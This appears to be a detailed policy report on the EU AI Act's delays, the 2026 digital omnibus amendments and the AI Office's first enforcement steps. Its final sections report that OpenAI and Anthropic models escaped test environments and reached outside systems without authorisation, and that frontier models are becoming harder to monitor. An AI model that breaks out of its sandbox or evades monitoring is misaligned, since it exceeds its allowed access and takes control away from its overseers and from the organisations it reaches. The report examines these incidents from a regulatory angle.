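The Commission was not going to propose any amendment until the end of the year, months after the duties for models began. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, suggested an informal agreement for the meantime in an interview with Bertuzzi (2025), *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. If the code was late, the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement the rules. The Commission approved the code before the August deadline, so this condition was never met.

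Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first head of government to call for a pause. He told the Swedish parliament it was "confusing" for the Act to take effect without common standards, according to VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out*. Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) reported that his office had confirmed on 25 June that he would raise the matter with other EU leaders that week.

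Once the code existed, calls for delay increasingly concerned only high-risk systems. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and central banker, took this position on 16 September at a conference that von der Leyen hosted to mark a year since his 2024 report, which had shaped the Commission's economic agenda. He called the Act a source of uncertainty, but said that codes of practice and Commission guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". He wanted to pause only the next stage, on high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks", according to the text in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025).

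His speech mattered more to the Commission than an industry letter, since von der Leyen had asked him for the original report and praised his advice. But he gave little evidence for a pause. He gave an estimate of what data protection law costs European companies, but none for the AI Act. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reports that six days later a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table". His wording did not rule out a partial moratorium.

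Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency from Poland, kept pressing for a delay. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said on 10 October that companies lacked the right guidelines and standards, "and if they can’t comply, what’s the point?" Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* also lists Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters of pausing parts of the Act.

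Poland proposed a milder measure, described in CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*. National authorities would supervise high-risk systems from the planned date but impose no fines for the first six to twelve months. Where a standard was unfinished, companies could use other recognised solutions. This would have addressed the fear of punishment for honest mistakes while still giving the public some protection.

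### How late the standards were

The Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. These were to cover matters such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. The timetable then slipped repeatedly:

- The original deadline was April 2025, according to a presentation to member states in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).
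- In April 2025 the two bodies said that work then scheduled to finish in August would run into 2026, as Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported.
- A new request from the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which the main high-risk duties were due to begin.
- By September 2025 the bodies expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

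In October, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation on it went well. Comments from that consultation would be left for the next version. Even with these shortcuts, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the standards, at least two months after the duties were due to start.

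Olsen nevertheless exaggerated when she suggested that companies could not comply. A company can meet the Act's requirements without a harmonised standard, but it has to interpret the law itself and may have to redo the work when the standards arrive. For a large company this is mostly a cost, but a small one might decide not to launch its product. The late standards were a good reason to give companies more time on high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the Commission later made them the official basis for a postponement of at most 16 months.

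### Pressure from the US government

The US government separately pressed the EU, at first more about the code than the timetable. On 25 April 2025, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) revealed in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments. The Mission said the EU should not adopt the code in its current form and complained that several elements were not in the Act. Kaplan made the same objection in July.

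*Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, reports that the letter called the code too burdensome and raised concerns about the Act as a whole. The US government also offered EU officials access to its technology experts. It is not known to have asked for a pause.

Meta had said publicly that it would seek the administration's help. Kaplan told an event in Brussels in February that the US government was ready to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure it understood "what we experience". Meta's complaints therefore probably reached Washington, but this does not prove that the company was involved in the letter. In May an EU official said American companies remained "very proactive" in drafting the code and had not changed their attitude because of the new administration, Euronews (2025) reported. After the code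 appeared, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it.

Other American complaints in the same period were about EU technology law in general.

| Date | What happened | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump called EU technology rules "a form of taxation" | EU regulation of technology companies |
| February 2025 | Vice-President JD Vance criticised "excessive" regulation | EU regulation in general |
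| April 2025 | The US Mission wrote to the Commission and governments | The code, and the AI Act as a whole |
| April 2025 | A National Security Council spokesman called EU fines on Apple and Meta "economic extortion" | The Digital Markets Act |
| August 2025 | Trump threatened steep tariffs on countries whose digital rules or taxes harm US companies | Digital taxes and technology regulation |
| November 2025 | A senior EU official said the EU was "engaging" with the administration | Changes to the AI Act and other digital laws |

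Neither the tariff threat that PYMNTS describes nor a further US threat in December 2025 singled out the AI Act. In December, the US Trade Representative's office warned of fees and restrictions on European service companies in response to EU fines, taxes and rules. The office named Mistral and the advertising group Publicis, both of which had signed the July letter asking for a pause.

Threats of this kind could still affect the Act, because a Commission worried about tariffs has a reason to avoid new disputes over technology, whichever law Washington has in mind. Draghi said in his September speech that people had cited Europe's dependence on American defence as a reason for accepting a trade deal largely on US terms. The official's remark in November is the most direct evidence that the two sides discussed changing the AI Act itself, but the Financial Times did not name the official, and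 Reuters could not immediately verify the newspaper's report (*EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*, 2025).

Asked about US pressure on 7 November, the Commission's Regnier said the EU listened to concerns but that the decision was not one for a third country, according to Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). The US letter had been aimed at the code, which the Commission approved in August. By the autumn, the Commission was considering relief for high-risk systems. European governments had asked for this relief, and late standards were a separate reason to grant it. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, but it does not explain why the relief was for high-risk systems.

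### The case against delay

Opponents of a delay kept up their campaign after Regnier's refusal because they expected the simplification package to reopen the question. On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine experts wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners. The signatories included the consumer organisation BEUC, Amnesty International, the European Disability Forum and the legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Karen Yeung. Their *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, said that nobody had produced credible evidence that a delay was necessary or would work. It asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change.

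Their sharpest argument was that companies were asking for extra time because the standards were late, when "industry actors are currently those mainly responsible for delaying this process". The standards bodies said the work was slow because the subject was new and technically difficult, agreement took time, and many of the experts who had joined had never written a standard. Companies do have a large part in this work, but that does not show that they delayed it on purpose.

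The incentive is a more serious problem than the blame, because companies that dislike the duties have a reason to slow the standards down if the EU starts the duties only when the standards are ready. Standerski recognised this even though he favoured a conditional delay. He said some people feared that the date would never come, while others thought a fixed six-month delay would leave everyone in the same position when it ended. A final deadline, after which the duties apply even if the standards are unfinished, would limit the problem.

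Opponents of a delay also warned that talking about one made it more likely. In October the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe described a "vicious circle" in which governments unsure of the dates put off appointing the authorities that should enforce the Act, and the missing authorities become another reason for delay. Virkkunen had made a similar point in June, when she told ministers that the debate had already made companies less willing to take part in the process. In a second letter, on 23 September, 31 organisations blamed the Commission's silence for national governments' hesitation, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*.

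The July letter also cited the Commission's first omnibus, on sustainability. The Commission had presented it as simplification, but the letter's signers thought it had greatly weakened the law, and the Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared it. The signers feared that postponing the AI Act would likewise become an opportunity to rewrite it. The companies' letter gave them grounds for this fear, since the companies wanted "further simplification" as well as time.

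The July letter asked the Commission to concentrate on implementing the Act and to set up the advisory forum that the Act provides for. Neither step would have produced the standards in time, and the letter offered no solution for companies that would have to comply in August 2026 without them.

Members of the European Parliament were less united than the campaigners. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, thought a delay acceptable because companies "need time and need to know what it is they have to adhere to", as quoted in IAPP's *Navigate 2025* (2025), but he warned that a long delay would deprive the Act of the momentum it needed. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German member Axel Voss, said that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Zenner still thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans "when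 there's just a little bit of opposition".

### Early November 2025

The Commission was due to adopt its simplification package on 19 November. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) describes a draft under which companies that broke the high-risk rules would have a one-year grace period. This was closer to Poland's proposal to suspend fines than to the two-year pause that companies had requested. Commission officials and national governments were still discussing the draft informally, and it could change before adoption.

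On 7 November Regnier said the Commission had not decided but was engaged in a "reflection". He now called the package the "appropriate framework" for some of the concerns companies and governments had raised. The Commission also told Fortune (2025) that it would always remain "fully behind the AI Act". The high-risk duties were still due to begin in August 2026, and the model duties had been in force for three months.

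## The digital omnibus, from proposal to law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act as part of the digital omnibus. They became law eight months later and were the first formal changes to the Act since its adoption in 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council accepted the latest dates the Commission had proposed, but they rejected several of its other concessions to companies and added a ban it had not proposed.

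### What the Commission proposed

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk duties would start after the Commission confirmed that enough help with compliance was available, in the form of harmonised standards, guidelines or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself). Companies would have six months from that confirmation to prepare for the duties on sensitive uses such as hiring, and twelve months for those on AI inside products such as medical devices. If the confirmation came late or not at all, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

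Some systems would avoid the duties for much longer. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The proposal moved this cut-off along with the duties, and it made clear that once one unit has been sold before the cut-off, the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. Under the original timetable, a recruitment tool first sold in October 2027 would have had to comply from the start. With a cut-off in December 2027, its provider can keep selling it without complying unless its design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

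The proposal also contained these changes:

- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would get six extra months, until 2 February 2027.
- Small mid-caps, which are companies just above the EU's size limit for small and medium-sized enterprises, would get much of the relief that smaller companies already had, including simpler documentation.
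- Companies would no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission and member states would encourage them to do so instead.
- A company that decided its system was not high-risk, although it was meant for a sensitive area, would no longer have to register it in an EU database. It would still have to document its reasons.
- All developers and users of AI could process sensitive personal data where necessary to find and correct bias. The Act had allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.
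- The AI Office would become the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

Small mid-caps would also face lower maximum fines. For most companies the maximum is the higher of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, but for small companies it is the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that broke a rule carrying a fine of up to 3% or €15 million would face a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million.

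The Commission estimated that the amendments could save €297 million to €433 million. It consulted companies and the public, and a call for evidence in the autumn drew 513 responses. But it did not prepare the full impact assessment that civil society groups had asked for in July. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no alternatives worth comparing. That is hard to accept for the high-risk dates, since Poland had already suggested starting the duties on time and suspending the fines.

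If The Irish Times described the early-November draft accurately, the Commission made its proposal more generous to companies before publishing it, replacing a one-year grace period with a postponement. During a grace period, companies have duties but are not punished for breaking them, whereas a postponement delays the duties themselves. Model providers got neither, as the proposal left the deadlines and fines for models unchanged and gave extra time for marking to generative systems such as chatbots, not to the models behind them.

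### How far the missing standards justified the delay

The Commission justified the delay by citing the missing standards and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities and of the bodies that certify products. It argued that these problems would make compliance more expensive than the EU had intended.

For sensitive uses, the standards bodies' timetable supports the argument for delay. They aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026, two to five months after the duties were due to begin. Virkkunen had wanted companies to have a year to comply once the standards were final, and a start on 2 December 2027 would give them about that long if the standards bodies met their target.

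The argument is weaker for AI inside products. Those duties were due to begin in August 2027, which already left between seven and ten months after the target date. A delay of four or five months would have given these companies a year to prepare, but the Commission allowed up to twelve. It wanted to keep a gap between the two groups, as in the original Act, and to leave enough time for adaptation. Product makers may also need a certification body to check their systems, and there were too few of these bodies. The standards bodies had missed deadlines before, so the extra time was also a sensible precaution.

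Companies were waiting for help from the Commission as well as from the standards bodies. The proposal lists a dozen subjects on which the Commission was still preparing guidelines, including which systems count as high-risk and how to meet the requirements for them.

Governments were late too. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, designated supervisory authorities in 2025 but did not announce its central AI regulator until 30 July 2026. That was three days before the high-risk duties would have begun, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026).

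The AI Office was already responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the code of practice was already in place. The Commission listed the code among the measures that had made the rules clearer.

### Eight months in Parliament and the Council

The two legislators had to change the Act by 2 August 2026. Otherwise, the high-risk duties would have begun then, as originally scheduled, without the standards in place.

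The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties followed with a joint report on 18 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, allowing talks with the Council and the Commission to begin.

Negotiators had expected to finish in late April but could not agree on Annex I, the Act's list of product-safety laws, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal briefing on Mondaq. For products in Section A of the annex, such as toys and medical devices, companies must follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly as well as the law for their product. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the EU writes similar requirements into the product law, and most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Manufacturers whose products move from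 Section A to Section B therefore no longer have to follow two laws.

The compromise moved only machinery out of Section A. The Commission must add requirements for AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The other products, including medical devices and toys, stay in Section A, but the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the AI Act's duties it can limit because the product law protects people at least as well. The Commission had proposed neither change.

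The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). The Official Journal published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

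| Subject | 2024 Act | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that help is available, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
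| AI literacy | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Authorities encourage companies | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Systems in sensitive areas judged not high-risk | Companies must register them | No registration | Companies must register them, with less information |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All providers and users, if necessary | All providers and users, if strictly necessary |
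| "Nudification" tools | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | No change | Requirements move to the Machinery Regulation |
| Duties of model providers | From 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Enforcement against model providers | From 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |

### Where the legislators were stricter, and where they were not

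Parliament and the Council in one sense gave firms more time to meet the high-risk duties than the Commission had proposed. The final law sets fixed start dates, which are the latest ones the proposal allowed. Under the proposal, if the standards had been ready and the Commission had confirmed this on 1 January 2027, the duties for sensitive uses would have begun on 1 July 2027, five months earlier than under the final law.

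But companies can plan for fixed dates, and the Commission no longer has to make a decision that businesses and governments would have lobbied it to put off. Companies also have less reason to slow down work on the standards. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that the Commission should have the necessary support ready in time, "to avoid further delays". But nothing in the law stops the EU from postponing the duties again.

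The legislators also narrowed the group of products subject to high-risk duties, a change the Commission had not suggested. AI that only assists users, improves performance or makes a product more convenient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Member states got an extra year to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under official supervision.

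On many other points the final law is stricter than the proposal. Companies must still support AI literacy among their staff, although they don't have to guarantee a particular level. They must still register systems they have judged not to be high-risk, so that authorities and the public can notice doubtful judgments. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) records that the legislators rejected the Commission's plan to abolish this duty. The legislators also restored the rule that companies may use sensitive data to counter bias only where strictly necessary. Small mid-caps get the lower maximum fines for most breaches, but not for banned practices.

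The extra time for marking AI output fell from six months in the proposal to four in the law. As Wilson Sonsini points out, it covers only machine-readable marks and only systems on the market before 2 August 2026. A company that launched an image generator in September 2026 had to mark its output from the first day. Chatbot providers also got no extra time to tell people they are talking to an AI.

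The largest addition was the ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it as the Act's ninth prohibited practice. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people, as well as child sexual abuse material. The scandal over such images from xAI's Grok broke in January 2026, after the Commission had published its proposal. The preamble refers to the "widespread use" of such systems since the Act's adoption but doesn't name Grok.

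The ban covers more than apps made for this purpose. A provider also breaks it by selling a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to produce such material without significant technical changes. The safeguards must take account of likely misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or others report. An isolated failure in a well-protected system would therefore not normally be a breach. A company or public body that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make such material.

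The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, including to systems already on the market. It is probably the most serious new risk in the omnibus for developers of image generators, because banned practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

### What changed for providers of general-purpose models

The adopted text contains no pause for models, although the business leaders' letter of July 2025 had asked for one. The text does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which define models with systemic risk and set the duties of model providers. It also does not amend Articles 88 to 94, on the AI Office's powers over those providers, or Article 101, on their fines. Cooley and Wilson Sonsini confirm that the AI Office's enforcement powers still took effect on 2 August 2026. The August 2027 deadline for older models did not change either.

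The omnibus also left the threshold for presumed systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, although the chairs of the code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to raise it. Article 51 already lets the Commission change the threshold without the omnibus, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity and changed who judges whether a code is adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board used to do this together. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Commission now decides, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. If the drafters revise the code, member states can advise against the new version but can't prevent the Commission from accepting it.

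The amendments left a small inconsistency in Article 53, which still refers to an "approved" code although the Commission can no longer approve one by implementing act. According to the preamble, providers can rely on any code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, so signatories were no worse off.

The change with the greatest practical effect makes the AI Office the only supervisor of products that developers build on their own models, such as ChatGPT, even when different companies in the same group make the model and the product. The 2024 Act already let the office supervise these products, but not exclusively. National authorities still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts. The AI Office also supervises AI inside very large online platforms, such as Grok on X.

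OpenAI would therefore deal with one regulator if it sold a recruitment tool built on its own model. A European start-up selling a similar tool built on OpenAI's model would deal with national authorities, which may interpret the rules differently. The Commission argued that a single supervisor would spare companies duplicate procedures and help member states that lack specialists. The arrangement mostly benefits companies large enough to develop their own models, but it also puts them under an authority that knows more about how those models work.

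The Commission had planned to define the AI Office's powers over these systems later, in an implementing act. Parliament and the Council put them in the Act itself. The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can make a company's promises binding. If a company does not comply with its orders, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €14 million a day:

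0.05 × €100 billion ÷ 365 ≈ €13.7 million

These powers concern AI systems. The separate articles on models let the AI Office demand documents and test a model, but they do not mention inspections of premises. If a company's product and model are closely connected, inspecting the product could reveal a lot about the model.

The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its wider role, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission. The legislators added a requirement to give the office adequate resources, but only within the normal budget procedure, so the law does not guarantee the other 38 posts.

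Model providers may now process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in their models, under the same strict conditions as providers of high-risk systems. They also have a stricter obligation to customers who build high-risk systems. Article 25 requires the supplier of a component to agree in writing with such a customer on the information, technical access and other help the customer needs to comply. The amended article expressly includes suppliers of AI models, and the legislators made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

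The Commission had not proposed any change to Article 25. Developers that publish general-purpose models under an open-source licence can't use the article's exemption for free tools, so the duty to make written agreements with customers could apply to them too. It is unclear how they would do this with customers who just download a model. The article is part of the high-risk rules, so the duty takes effect when those rules do, on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas.

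## Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. By early December it had not announced a fine or a finding that any model provider had broken the rules, but it was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code. Their cases concern models that got out of test environments, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing.

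### The powers and the order of their use

Until August 2026 the AI Office relied on providers' goodwill. Earlier that year, European officials wanted to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried them. IAPP reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission's Thomas Regnier responded that once its enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. Anthropic did offer ENISA access before August, as Pisonero Hernández notes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but it did so by choice.

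The AI Office still uses informal contact alongside its new powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, which began in 2025, staff discuss with a provider how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks and how it could improve. The office may use its formal powers if dialogue is "not sufficient".

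| Step | What the AI Office can do | Use announced or reported by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Discuss a provider's practices and seek improvements | Since August 2025 |
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies in August, OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Model evaluation | Test a model, if necessary with independent experts | None |
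| Corrective measures | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk | None |
| Market restriction | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | Penalise a provider for breaking the Act | None |

The Act itself sets some of this order. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. Under Article 93, it can demand safeguards against a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern.

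The Commission can fine a provider early in a case for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. A case can also end without a fine. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

Detailed rules of procedure followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine. The provider can see the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings, so the Commission has not yet found a breach when it opens proceedings.

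The AI Office can also learn of problems from outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. A third tool is open to everyone, but it covers AI systems that the office supervises, such as chatbots, rather than models. An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on pirated books would have no obvious channel among these three, but could still use the complaints procedure that the code requires signatories to have.

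### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also reach the regulator through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members are in a public document called the Vademecum. Meta and other companies that have not signed have no seat on the taskforce.

The Taskforce discusses and comments but does not take binding decisions, and it may hear from outsiders. Werner compares it with the permanent taskforce under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, which also brings companies and the Commission together around voluntary commitments. The AI Office must call a meeting at least once a year and can call more, on its own initiative or at the members' request. The group has met more often than required, holding its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026.

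That meeting shows how taskforce membership can help a company. Besides the "marginal-risk" clauses, members discussed a commitment to let rights holders find out about web crawlers and how they obey robots.txt, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office also explained how companies could analyse a model's use after release to find risks that earlier tests had missed. Five weeks later, it formally asked providers how they monitored their models after release, so members had already heard its views on one of its first enforcement questions. Non-signatories could read the published summary but could not ask the office to explain it.

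### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found them more complicated than the title suggested. He writes that the office's approach had been "very cooperative" before August.

The Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the news site Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had written to them, and that none had replied when Euractiv published its report.

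Judging by the number of recipients, the office also wrote to companies that had not signed the code. The public list of signatories had 22 names at the time, including xAI. Even if all 22 received a request, at least nine other companies did too. A few of those may have signed without agreeing to be named, but probably not all nine.

The questions fell into two groups. Regnier said they mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). On copyright, the office asked how companies complied with EU law and whether they had published the required summary of their training content. The safety questions, which went to developers of the most advanced models, covered these subjects:

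- cybersecurity and the physical protection of the model, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- the access that outside evaluators get, and what the company does about their recommendations;
- how the company monitors the use of a model after releasing it.

Accounts differ on how the two groups of questions are related. Nemko Digital describes separate copyright requests to more than 30 companies, while Mätzler describes a general request with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Both could be right if all recipients got the basic questions and only some also got the safety questions.

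In both accounts, the questions varied with the risk of a company's models, and neither mentions different questions for signatories and non-signatories. Signing may still have affected which companies got a request. Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the safety requests to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Signatories have more occasions for such dialogue, so some may have avoided a formal request. But the technical dialogues are also open to non-signatories, and the Commission has not said which developers it left out.

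### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before they told the public, according to Commission officials quoted in a news report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The two companies then handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews account, the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The office had announced that it would make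 formal demands only after voluntary cooperation fell short.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, whether people can still monitor them, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

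A request for information is a preliminary step, and the Commission had not opened formal proceedings when headlines in October, such as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), already referred to an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

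OpenAI may also have to answer for an earlier incident. In May 2026, its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the incident report that the AI Act required. This is the most direct public evidence that a signatory failed to meet one of its duties. It does not show whether OpenAI deliberately withheld the report or mistakenly judged that the incident did not require one.

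### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Two provisions of the AI Act favour the companies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for such work. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. A model in a laboratory is not yet a product, even if it accidentally reaches real computer systems.

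Article 2 makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that a test falls under this exception once the model enters another organisation's network. But the Act describes real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run to gather data, and an accidental entry hardly fits that description.

The Commission's better argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. The Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the July incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company would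 have breached its duty by preparing poorly for the test, which the research exemption would not excuse.

This works best for a model that its provider goes on to release. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident attributes "the broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally. Andrš argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The preamble partly supports this. It exempts a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to its products and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Judges can use a preamble to interpret an article, but not to override it.

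The Commission could also rely on its guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as part of the same model. It could argue that the research model was already on the market in another form, but only if that model came from the same run as one that OpenAI sells in Europe.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the July incidents happened before the AI Office could fine anyone. The Commission may therefore find it easier to build a case on how the companies have assessed their risks since 2 August 2026 than on the incidents. Such a case would also fit the Commission's questions about what the companies have changed.

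In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the Act may not require reports of future ones. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health or property, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. A model could escape, do little damage and fall outside this definition, although its escape might reveal as much about the company's safeguards as a destructive one. The code does not cover such near-misses either.

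If the companies are right, a developer can use its most capable models internally for months without any obligations to the AI Office for them. Even if the Commission is right, it can't use its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the market, on a model that was never there. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He suggested that regulators specify what they could require in future, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. Only the EU's courts can settle what the Act covers, and they will probably do so only if a company challenges a Commission decision.

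### What signing has been worth so far

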